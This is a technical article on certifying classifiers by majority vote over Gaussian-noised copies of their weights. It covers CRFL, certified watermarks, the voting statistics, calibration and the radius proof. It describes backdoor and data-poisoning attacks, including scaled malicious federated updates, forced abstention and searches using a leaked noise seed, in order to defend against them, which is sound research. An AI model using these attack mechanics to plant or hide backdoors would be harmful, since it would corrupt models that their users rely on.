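# Randomised smoothing over model parameters: certifying a classifier by majority vote over noisy copies of its weights

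## Certified predictions, and where the noise can be added

Weight smoothing (some papers call it parameter smoothing) turns a trained neural network into a classifier whose answers carry a mathematical guarantee. The method makes many copies of the network, adds random Gaussian noise to the weights of each, runs every copy on the same input, and returns the class that most of them choose. If the majority is large enough, the same class would provably win a vote among noisy copies of any other network whose weights lie within a certain distance of the original's. Researchers have used such guarantees to limit the damage from poisoned training data, to show that a stolen model still carries its owner's mark, and to bound what a model can learn from protected data. The method is derived from a better-known one that adds noise to the input instead of the weights.

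### Two things an attacker can change

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one class from a fixed set. Its answer depends as much on the weights w, the numbers inside the network that training has adjusted, as on x. In *CRFL*, a paper on certifiably robust federated learning, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the classifier as h(w; x), a function of two arguments, either of which can change.

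In normal use, only the input x changes. The weights stay fixed after training, while the network classifies one photograph after another. The best-known attack also changes the input. An attacker takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the network returns a different class.

An attacker with a copy of the network can edit its weights directly. For example, a thief might keep training a stolen model to try to erase the owner's watermark. An attacker can also change the weights indirectly by tampering with the training data, usually to plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class whenever it appears in an input. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own machines and a central server combines their updates, an attacker can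 do both at once. Xie and colleagues study participants who train on backdoored data and then scale up the resulting weight update before sending it, so that it outweighs the honest ones. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies tampering with test inputs as evasion and tampering with training data as poisoning.

A smoothing defence has to add noise to whatever the attacker can change. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) show this most clearly in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*. They train a model to give deliberately odd labels to a small trigger set of images, so that its owner can later recognise a copy. The model's accuracy on that set depends on both the images and the weights. An input attack perturbs the images while the weights stay fixed. Someone who steals the model can change only the weights,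 because the owner chooses which images to test, so Bansal and colleagues add noise to the weights.

### What a certificate is

A certificate is a proof that a smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under *any* change of a stated kind, up to a stated size. The change might be a vector added to the pixels or to the weights. The certified radius is the size of the largest change the proof covers. An empirical defence has no such proof, only evidence that every attack tried on it so far has failed.

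The most successful empirical defence on the input side is adversarial training, which generates altered images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that even with this defence, one typically cannot tell whether an answer is truly robust or the attack was just not good enough. Stronger attacks later broke many other heuristic defences. Bansal and colleagues recount how attackers also defeated three watermarking schemes from 2017 and 2018 within a few years, by combining further training with regularisation (a penalty on the weights), although the schemes' designers had reported some resistance to removal. Both groups offer certificates as a way out of this cycle of new defences and stronger attacks.

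Certification methods are either exact or conservative. An exact method takes a network, an input and a radius, and determines whether a harmful change exists within that radius. Cohen and colleagues report that by 2019 no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. A conservative method either proves that no harmful change exists or declines to answer, and it may decline even when none exists. Smoothing is conservative, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an attack. Its certificates are also statistical, because they rest on a finite number of noisy runs, and each has a small failure probability, α, that the user chooses in advance.

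A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius, and that answer may be wrong. It also covers only one kind of change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters many pixel values and can move it far outside the certified radius, though any person would still recognise the picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certification is not yet ready for meaningful use in deployed systems, and they count users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness among the security risks.

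### Input smoothing

Input smoothing keeps the weights fixed and adds noise to the input x. A few researchers first tried similar schemes as heuristic defences, without proofs. Lecuyer and colleagues then obtained a first guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy, the theory of releasing statistics without exposing individuals, and Li and colleagues improved on it. Both guarantees understated how robust the smoothed classifier was. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible guarantee, and later work on weights builds on it.

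Take a base classifier h with its weights w fixed, and choose a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P[h(w; x + ε) = c] is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

In words: add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, see which class the base classifier returns, and report the class that is most probable over all such draws. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's probability and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

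R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is Euclidean (ℓ2), the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from it falls below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

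Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier returns "dog" for at least 90% of the noisy versions of a photograph. No other class can then have more than 10%, so R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers an attacker who changes one value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or a hundred values by 16 levels each. The radius would be 1.16 with a vote of 99% and 0.13 with a vote of 60%, and a vote of 50% would give no certificate.

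These radii are far smaller than the noise. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image holds 150,528 numbers, and a typical draw of noise at σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194, about 300 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the method can be seen as using large random changes to drown out small deliberate ones.

This works because the noisy inputs before and after a small attack overlap. The noisy versions of x form a round cloud centred on x, and an attacker who moves the input to x + δ moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds largely coincide, however many dimensions the image has, so most of the noisy images that the base classifier might receive after the attack are ones it might equally have received before. The attacker chooses δ but does not control the noise, and any region of image space that contains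 90% of the first cloud, whatever its shape, must also contain more than a small fraction of the second.

The winner's probability falls the most when the base classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that case it falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In the example, an attack of length 0.3 could reduce the 90% to 75% at most. An attack would need a length of at least 0.64 to reduce it to 50%, at which point the winner no longer has a majority.

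Other researchers soon afterwards published a more general result, cited by Cohen and colleagues, that makes the formula easier to remember. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the probability of any class changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The winner can fall at that rate while the runner-up rises at the same rate, so the gap between them closes by at most 2/σ per unit. Closing it completely therefore takes a distance of at least R, which is σ/2 times the gap.

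The theorem is tight. If p_A and p_B are all one knows about the base classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius, because for any longer δ some base classifier has the same vote at x and a different winner at x + δ. The theorem also needs no assumption about the base classifier, including its architecture, size or smoothness. It does need the two probabilities, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* estimates them from 100,000 noisy versions of each image, with α set at 0.001.

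Because the network could be of any size, Cohen and colleagues were able to certify classifiers on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in a thousand classes, where no certified defence other than smoothing had proved feasible. Researchers score such classifiers by certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs classified correctly with at least a given certified radius. At a radius of 0.5 in the input, their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, and the heavier noise needed for that radius reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several later papers that find this trade-off to be inherent in smoothed models.

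### Moving the noise to the weights

Noise can be added in places other than the input pixels. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) describes PixelDP, the method of Lecuyer and colleagues, as adding a layer of random noise to the network's architecture. *RAB* (2020), a defence against backdoors, adds noise to the training data as well as to the test input. Its smoothed classifier reduces to the input-smoothed one when the training noise is zero. Otherwise, each noisy version of the training set produces a different network and the vote is taken over these networks, so a thousand votes require a thousand training runs.

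Weight smoothing gets its many models out of a single run. One trains the network once and then adds the noise to w:

h_s(w; x) = the class c for which P[h(w + ε; x) = c] is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

When the noise is added to the weights, the input x is held fixed. The 2019 theorem still applies, because it holds for any function that takes a vector and returns a class, whether the vector lists pixel values or weights. R is now a distance between two sets of weights. The certificate covers any change to the weights within that distance, deliberate or accidental, but gives no protection against an altered test input. It covers poisoned data only once someone has worked out how far a given amount of poison can move the weights, and most of the theoretical work in *CRFL* is devoted to this step.

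Xie and colleagues describe *CRFL* as, to the best of their knowledge, the first work to study parameter smoothing rather than input smoothing. Some of the ingredients were older. They cite a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues in which clipping the participants' updates and adding Gaussian noise weakened backdoors in federated learning, but without a guarantee. Guarantees about changed weights also existed before *CRFL*. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues computed the exact smallest change to a network's weights that removes a watermark, though Bansal and colleagues report that the method could be applied only to a network with 150 hidden neurons.

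In learning theory, PAC-Bayes analysis bounds how often a model will err on data it has not seen, and it often uses majority votes over classifiers drawn from a probability distribution Q. If Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, the majority vote is a weight-smoothed classifier. However, the PAC-Bayes bounds concern average error on new data, not whether a particular answer stays the same when the weights change. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) combines such votes with input smoothing.

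The serious challenge to the claim comes from the watermark work. Bansal and colleagues published their paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, a year after *CRFL* appeared there. But an online bibliography lists a manuscript by six of the eight authors, *Certified Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2020). The entry was created on 18 November 2020, about seven months before *CRFL* came out, and gives only a title, a list of names and a year. The title is nearly identical to that of the 2022 paper, so the manuscript probably already put noise on the weights, but the entry does not establish this, or that anyone outside the group could read the manuscript at the time.

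The two groups also smooth different things. Xie and colleagues take a majority vote over classes for a single input, while Bansal and colleagues take the median of the noisy copies' accuracies on the whole trigger set. *CRFL* therefore has a good claim to the first published certificate from a majority vote over noisy weights. Some months earlier, Bansal and colleagues probably introduced the broader idea of smoothing over a model's weights to get a guarantee. A later paper, *Dimension-Independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, credits them with the first watermark certificate against ℓ2 changes to the weights.

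## How the noisy copies vote, and what the confidence means

In practice, a weight-smoothed classifier must estimate its class probabilities from the votes of a finite number of noisy copies, with an allowance for sampling error. Xie and colleagues do this with Algorithm 2 of their paper, which the central server runs after federated training.

### The voting procedure

The server starts from the final weights w and follows five steps.

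1. It makes M noisy copies of the network, each with its own draw of noise. The standard setting in the experiments was M = 1,000 and σ = 0.01.
2. It runs the test input x through all M copies and counts how many return each class.
3. It takes the two classes with the most votes and divides their counts by M to get their vote shares.
4. It subtracts a safety margin from the winner's share, which gives the lower bound p_A, and adds the same margin to the runner-up's share, which gives the upper bound p_B.
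5. If p_A is greater than p_B, it returns the winning class along with a certified radius that depends on the two bounds. Otherwise it abstains and records a radius of zero.

The server carries out step 1 once and uses the same M copies for every test input, whereas input smoothing draws new noise for each input. Xie and colleagues certified 5,000 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A thousand votes on each image would take five million draws of input noise, but only 1,000 draws of weight noise.

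### How many votes the winner needs

The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Here each copy contributes a 1 if it votes for a given class and a 0 if it does not. If the class has true probability p, the chance that its share of M votes exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−2Mt²). Setting this equal to the failure probability α and solving for t gives the margin:

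t = √(ln(1/α) / 2M).

The paper prints N instead of M in this formula, which must be a mistake, because N elsewhere stands for the number of participants in the federated training, and the sample here consists of votes. With the 20 participants of the MNIST experiment, the printed formula would give a margin of 0.42, so the winner would need a lead of 832 votes out of 1,000.

With M = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the correct margin is 0.0588. The server subtracts this margin from the winner's share of the vote and adds it to the runner-up's, so the winner must lead by at least twice the margin, or 118 votes. Suppose 830 copies predict "7", 120 predict "1" and the other 50 predict various other classes. Then p_A is 0.830 − 0.0588 = 0.771 and p_B is 0.120 + 0.0588 = 0.179. Because p_A is larger, the server returns "7".

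Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives a looser bound than necessary, because it allows for the same sampling error whatever the share. A share near 0 or 1 varies much less from sample to sample than a share near 1/2, and the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound accounts for this. Its lower bound is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability α. If all M copies agree, p^M = α, so the lower bound is p_A = α^(1/M). With 1,000 unanimous votes this is 0.993, compared with 0.941 from Hoeffding's inequality.

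| Votes for winner and runner-up, out of 1,000 | Hoeffding p_A and p_B | Exact binomial p_A and p_B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 0.941 and 0.059 | 0.993 and 0.007 |
| 830 and 120 | 0.771 and 0.179 | 0.791 and 0.155 |
| 540 and 430 | 0.481 and 0.489 (abstain) | 0.491 and 0.479 |

The exact bound takes no extra computation. It helps most when the vote is nearly unanimous, which is also where the certified radius grows fastest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* used it in 2019 for noise on the input. In *IPCert*, Jiang, Fang and Gong use it for noise on the weights, in a method for recognising stolen models. They also take 10,000 votes instead of 1,000, which would cut even the Hoeffding margin to 0.019.

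Adding votes helps more than loosening α. Xie and colleagues found that a larger M gave larger certified radii, while certified accuracy changed little with α. α has little effect because it enters the formula only through its logarithm. Making α a hundred times smaller widens the margin by as much as discarding 40% of the votes.

### When the classifier abstains

Abstaining means only that the votes do not separate the top two classes. The smoothed classifier still has a most probable class, and more copies would usually reveal it. For input smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report abstentions on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway, so they reduced accuracy only slightly.

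Algorithm 2 abstains more often than necessary because it bounds the top two classes separately and compares the worst cases. For users who want an answer without a radius, Cohen and colleagues test the lead directly. They count only the votes for those two classes and ask whether a fair coin could plausibly have split them so unevenly. Suppose the winner has 300 votes out of 1,000, the runner-up has 200 and the rest are scattered. A fair coin would split the top two classes' 500 votes at least that unevenly about once in 100,000 tries, so this test returns the winner, whereas Algorithm 2 abstains because the lead of 100 is below the required 118.

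An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the right class only just ahead, so a vote over finitely many noisy copies will often fail to separate it from the runner-up. The same holds for a change to the weights. The certificate guarantees that the winner would stay the same with infinitely many copies, but 1,000 copies may not be enough to identify it.

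### Choosing and estimating with the same votes

Algorithm 2 uses the same votes to pick the leading classes and to estimate their probabilities, which makes the winner look more probable than it is. If ten classes were equally probable, each would get 100 votes out of 1,000 on average, but whichever came first would typically have about 115. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the class was chosen in advance, so it does not directly cover a class chosen because its count was high.

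Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using 100 votes to pick a candidate and a separate 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if a single rival held all the remaining probability. This is statistically sound, but it requires the winner to have more than half of the votes. If a class has 450 votes out of 1,000 and its nearest rival has 200, their method gives no certificate, whereas Algorithm 2 computes p_A = 0.391 and p_B = 0.259 and returns the class.

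Jiang and colleagues use a single set of votes and divide α by the number of classes to get bounds that are meant to hold for all classes at once. With ten classes, the same correction would raise the lead that Algorithm 2 requires from 118 votes to 136. A stricter version, which allows for an error in either direction on every class, would raise it to 141.

The omission probably did little harm in the federated experiments, because Hoeffding's margin has so much slack. The riskiest case is a near tie between two classes that each have almost half of the probability. Even then, the slightly less probable class would lead by 118 votes or more in only about one run in 10,000, well below the stated α of one in 1,000. Replacing Hoeffding's bound with the exact one would remove most of that slack, so anyone who does this should also add the correction for choosing the classes.

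### What α covers

Each bound can fail with probability α, so p_A and p_B both hold for a given input with probability at least 1 − 2α, or 99.8% at α = 0.001. Xie and colleagues certified 10,000 inputs from each of their two larger datasets, so one should allow for about ten failures of each bound per dataset.

Ten failures in 10,000 would barely affect a reported accuracy. Cohen and colleagues prove a correction that turns the measured certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true one. For 10,000 inputs and α = 0.001, the correction subtracts at most about 0.2 percentage points, and the bound holds with 99% probability. But their proof assumes that errors on different inputs are independent, which is reasonable when every image gets its own noise but false when all inputs share one set of noisy copies.

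Suppose the 1,000 weight draws happen to lean slightly towards "7". Every doubtful image of a 7 then gets too many votes for "7". The expected number of failures stays the same, but they may occur together. With independent errors, the chance of 100 or more failures among 10,000 inputs is practically zero. With shared copies, the only general bound left is Markov's inequality, which limits this chance to at most 10%. A real set of copies is unlikely to be nearly that bad, but the theory does not rule it out.

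Dividing α by the number of inputs makes the bound hold for all of them together, however strongly their errors are correlated. For 10,000 inputs, the winner would then need a lead of 180 votes instead of 118, or 192 if α is also corrected for the ten classes. The number of copies can stay at 1,000.

This repair works only if the choice of inputs does not depend on the noise. Once the server has fixed its copies, they form an ordinary ensemble of 1,000 networks that always gives the same answer to the same input. An attacker who obtained the copies, or the random seed behind them, could search for inputs on which these copies vote differently from a typical set. The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, so it would not protect against such inputs. Keeping the seed secret or drawing new copies from time to time would make the search harder.

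### Selecting the best copies

The owner of a fixed ensemble can also test the copies and keep the best ones. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, do this with language models. They make up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, add Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, score the copies on a small set of labelled examples, and take a vote among the best 50. They find that individual copies are better than the original at some tasks and worse at others. A copy's strengths and weaknesses therefore persist from one input to the next, which is why using the same copies for every input produces correlated errors.

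In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a model of seven billion weights on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, and accuracy rose from 66.6% to 90.8%. They then left the weights unchanged and instead gave each voter a fixed random preference for some output tokens over others. This worked at least as well on most reasoning tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. They conclude that the gains come from diverse answers, selection and voting, and do not depend on anything special about the weight settings near the original.

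Neither result is certified. The guarantee requires copies drawn at random from the Gaussian around w, and selecting among them changes their distribution. The vote share of the selected copies therefore does not estimate p_A, and a radius computed from it would be meaningless. An owner who wants both accuracy and a certificate has to improve the base classifier before adding noise, and then count every copy.

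### Three meanings of "confidence"

In the example with 830 votes, "confidence" could refer to any of three quantities. The first is the vote share, 83%. The second is the statistical confidence, 1 − α, which is 99.9% for each bound. This is how often such a bound would hold if one redrew the copies many times. The third is the chance that "7" is the correct answer, which the votes alone don't determine.

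The literature's terms make it easy to confuse the winner of the ideal vote with the true label. Xie and colleagues describe α as limiting the chance of "returning an incorrect label", but "incorrect" here means only that the label differs from the winner of the ideal vote. Cohen and colleagues call an answer accurate if it matches the ideal vote and correct if it matches the true label. With 10,000 votes per image on ImageNet, the classifier's answer was accurate and correct for 69% of images and accurate but incorrect for 30%, and it abstained on the remaining 1%. The incorrect answers had also passed the statistical test at α = 0.001.

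A wrong answer can win a high vote share because all the copies come from the same trained network. If the network learned something false from its training data, small random changes to its weights will rarely remove the error. A successful backdoor can have the same effect. If the attacker has moved the weights far enough, the copies are scattered around the poisoned weights and may vote almost unanimously for the attacker's class.

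The vote share also depends on the noise level, which has nothing to do with the truth of the answer. Take a linear classifier with two classes, which answers according to the sign of w · x (each weight times the matching input value, added up). Noise on the weights adds to this sum a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The winner's probability under the noise is therefore

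p = Φ(|w · x| / (σ‖x‖)).

Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for noise on the input. The quantity |w · x| / ‖x‖ is the distance from the trained weights w to the nearest weights that would change the answer. If this distance is 0.02, the winner gets about 69% of the votes at σ = 0.04, about 98% at σ = 0.01, and about 99.997% at σ = 0.005. The answer is the same each time, so it is no more likely to be right at 99.997% than at 69%. The vote share measures how far the trained weights are from a change of answer, in units of σ.

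Within a single noise level, predictions with higher vote shares may still be correct more often, but only experiments can show whether they are and by how much. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that predictions with a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. The smoothing theorem does not guarantee that vote shares are calibrated.

### Comparison with a Bayesian posterior

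Bayesian statistics also combines many versions of a network, but in order to measure uncertainty. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the training data D. The result, the posterior P(w | D), gives more probability to weights that explain the data better. To predict the class y of an input x, one averages the predictions of all possible weights:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw.

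If the model and the prior are right, this average is a sensible probability that the answer is correct.

Weight smoothing replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same width in every direction. A posterior is narrow in directions where the data constrain the weights and wide elsewhere, so its spread reflects what the network failed to learn. The spread of the smoothing noise depends only on the σ the user chose, usually for the sake of the certificate.

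Bayesian averaging uses each network's probabilities, whereas a majority vote uses only its top class. Suppose that, out of 1,000 copies in a two-class problem, 600 give class A a probability of 51% and the other 400 give it 5%. Class A wins the vote 600 to 400, but its average probability is about 33%, so a Bayesian average over the same copies would choose class B.

Some approximate Bayesian methods nevertheless come close to weight smoothing. Computing the posterior of a large language model is not feasible, so researchers often treat only a low-rank adapter as uncertain. The adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, includes training-free Bayesianization, which places a Gaussian around an already trained adapter, with equal width in all the directions the Gaussian covers. According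 to *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the method searches for an acceptable noise level without training the adapter further. In that paper's experiments, the prediction is an average over ten noisy samples.

Sampling around one trained solution can still give poor probabilities, even when training has adjusted the shape of the distribution. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual rate of correct answers, was 0.166 for draws around a single solution. Combining five such distributions, each from a separate training run, reduced the error to 0.054, although accuracy hardly changed (80.5% against 81.4%). The figure for the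 combination comes from only one run. A likely explanation is that separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, while samples around one network mostly make the same ones. If so, the copies in weight smoothing should have the same weakness.

### Whether agreement under noise predicts correct answers

Two experiments on language models tested how well agreement among noisy versions separates right answers from wrong ones. Both measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

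Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model from 2023, and generated ten answers to each. With random noise as the only source of variation, the ten answers differed more when the majority answer was wrong. They then combined the noise with ordinary random sampling of the output words. Measuring disagreement this way gave an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for ordinary sampling alone, and the accuracy of the majority answer stayed at about 24%. Their method differed slightly from weight smoothing because they added uniform noise to the network's internal activations, which roughly amounts to changing some of its weights.

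Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, got a less encouraging result when they added Gaussian noise to the weights themselves. For each of 8,398 multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability that a noisy copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, gave to the almost unaltered model's answer. This probability predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.60 over three random draws (range 0.53 to 0.65). The model's own uncertainty about its answer, which requires no noise, scored 0.69.

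The amount of noise probably explains much of the difference. Khan and T matched their noise to the rounding error from storing weights in only four bits, which is severe for such a small model. The three noisy copies answered 38% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 50% for the original model, and changed about half of its answers. Copies that damaged can disagree for reasons unrelated to the question. Across all their altered copies, including those made by rounding the weights, the more answers a copy changed, the worse it predicted errors. With three-bit rounding, one measure of disagreement tended to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.41), because an almost random copy disagrees most with confident answers.

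Khan and T compared single noisy copies with the original, so a vote of 1,000 copies might do better. Their results varied widely from one draw to the next. Averaging would remove that variation, but it would not help if the noise level were too high. Both models are also small by current standards. These results suggest that agreement between copies is some indication of whether an answer is right when the noise is light, but little indication when it is heavy.

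The usual way to correct poor calibration is to compare scores with results on labelled data. One could group held-out inputs by vote share and report the fraction of correct answers in each group instead of the share. Khan and T used a similar method on the small model's own confidence, and it cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.03. Adding the disagreement between copies brought no clear further improvement. Such a correction does not change the certificate, because p_A and p_B still come from the original votes.

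This kind of correction holds only for inputs like those in the labelled data. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which learns a distribution over adapter weights during training, found that corrections after training still worked when the data changed slightly, while the learned distribution helped calibration most when the data changed a lot. Backdoored inputs are an extreme case. Near-unanimous answers may be right 95% of the time on held-out data without the attacker's pattern, but that rate would not measure their accuracy on inputs that contain the pattern.

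## From the vote margin to a guaranteed distance in weight space

Fix one test input x, and let A be the class that wins the vote among noisy copies of the weights w. Given the bounds p_A and p_B, the central result of weight smoothing is that the smoothed classifier returns A for every set of weights w′ with

‖w′ − w‖ < R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In the example with 830 votes for "7" and 120 for "1", p_A was 0.771 and p_B was 0.179, so R is 0.83σ. At the noise level used in the federated experiments, σ = 0.01, the certified radius in weight space is 0.0083. A single weight could change by that much, or every weight in a network of a million weights could change by 0.0000083.

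Cohen and colleagues proved this theorem for noise on the input, and here we apply it to noise on the weights. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, also applies smoothing beyond the input, to certify predictions against altered training labels.

### The proof

Let δ be the change w′ − w. As with input smoothing, the noisy copies before and after the change form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, here centred on w and w + δ. For a fixed x, the base classifier divides weight space into one region per class, and these regions don't move when w changes. The old cloud has at least p_A of its probability in the region for class A. The proof finds the smallest probability that the new cloud could have there.

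At any point v in weight space, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

exp( δ·(v − w)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This likelihood ratio depends on v only through δ·(v − w), which measures how far v lies from w in the direction of the change. Moving v perpendicular to δ does not affect the ratio, however many weights the network has.

Suppose an opponent may design the base classifier, provided that the region for A contains p_A of the old cloud. To leave as little of the new cloud as possible in that region, the opponent should fill it with the points of lowest likelihood ratio first. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) likewise describes the least robust model as one that assigns the class to points that are likely before the change and unlikely after it. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular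 to δ.

That the half-space is the worst case follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 from the theory of statistical tests. Call the half-space H, and let t be the likelihood ratio on its boundary. Take any other region S that contains at least as much of the old cloud. Points in S but outside H have a ratio of at least t, and points in H but outside S have a ratio of at most t. Therefore

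P_new(S) − P_new(H) ≥ t × (P_old(S) − P_old(H)) ≥ 0,

and S cannot contain less of the new cloud than H does.

The rest takes place in one dimension. Measure position along δ, starting from w and in units of σ. The old cloud becomes a standard Gaussian, and H becomes everything below Φ⁻¹(p_A). The new cloud is the same Gaussian shifted by ‖δ‖/σ. After the change, the probability of A is therefore at least

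Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For a rival class B, the worst case is a half-space on the far side, towards which the cloud moves. B's probability can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Since Φ is increasing, A stays ahead of B as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Rearranging gives ‖δ‖ < R. The same argument holds for each rival, so A wins the vote.

For example, if p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.90σ. For the worst possible network, moving the weights by R in the worst direction lowers A's share of the vote from 70% to 35% and raises B's from 10% to 35%. The other classes, which occupy the slab between the two half-spaces, rise from 20% to about 30% in total.

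### What the votes leave out

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes this kind of certificate as the tightest "given only prediction probability". More information about the network sometimes makes it possible to certify a larger distance.

The certified radius can be much smaller than the distance the weights can actually move without changing the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example of this for inputs. Translated to weights, it is a network with a single weight, which returns B when that weight lies between −0.61 and 0.61 and A otherwise. With w = 0 and σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval and vote for A. Moving w in either direction takes more copies out of the interval, so A wins the vote at every possible w. The theorem nevertheless certifies a radius of only about 0.1, because a network with one flat boundary at that distance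 would also give A 54% of the vote.

For a two-class linear classifier, the certificate is exact. Putting the winner's probability, Φ(|w·x| / (σ‖x‖)), into the theorem gives R = |w·x| / ‖x‖, the true distance to the nearest weights that change the answer. The noise level σ cancels, so it affects the vote share but not the certified radius.

### Two ways to lose the guarantee

The proof compares two noise distributions of the same shape, so σ must not change when the weights do. Setting σ to 1% of the size of w, for instance, would break this condition, because σ would then change with w. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) relaxes the condition slightly for noise on the input, allowing σ to vary from one input to another as long as it is constant throughout the certified region. The same reasoning applies to noise on the weights.

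Selecting among the noisy copies also breaks the guarantee, even if an operator drops only those whose accuracy on a validation set has collapsed. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) study such filters in general in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The proof bounds the probability that a copy is both kept and votes for A. A's share of the kept votes is that probability divided by the probability that a copy is kept, which can also change when the centre of the cloud moves. In their one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1, the winner has 58% of the kept votes and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10.

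If the filter is a fixed rule, the operator can repair the certificate by keeping the discarded copies in the denominator as votes for no class. Suppose the operator drops 300 of 1,000 copies, and the remaining 700 include 560 votes for "7" and 70 for "1". Ignoring sampling error, the shares among the kept copies are 80% and 10%, which would give a radius of 1.06σ. The shares of all 1,000 are 56% and 7%, which support a radius of 0.81σ. Khilji and colleagues show that the larger radius is also valid if the set of weights the filter keeps is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. However, there is no reason to expect the weights with acceptable accuracy to form such a set.

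### The certificate in CRFL

Xie and colleagues reach their guarantee differently. They measure how far apart the two clouds are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions ν and ρ is

D_KL(ν‖ρ) = E_{W∼ν} [ log( ν(W) / ρ(W) ) ].

In words: draw a point from ν, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two densities there, and average over many draws. The result is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Here ρ is the cloud around the weights that the server holds, which an attacker may have poisoned, and ν is the cloud around the weights it would have obtained from clean data. According to their theorem, the two smoothed classifiers give the same answer if

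D_KL(ν‖ρ) ≤ −log( 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)² ).

To derive the condition, Xie and colleagues look for the distribution ν, within a given divergence of ρ, that most reduces A's lead over B. If A does not fall behind even under that distribution, the answer is safe. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) developed the approach they adapt, for smoothed models in general.

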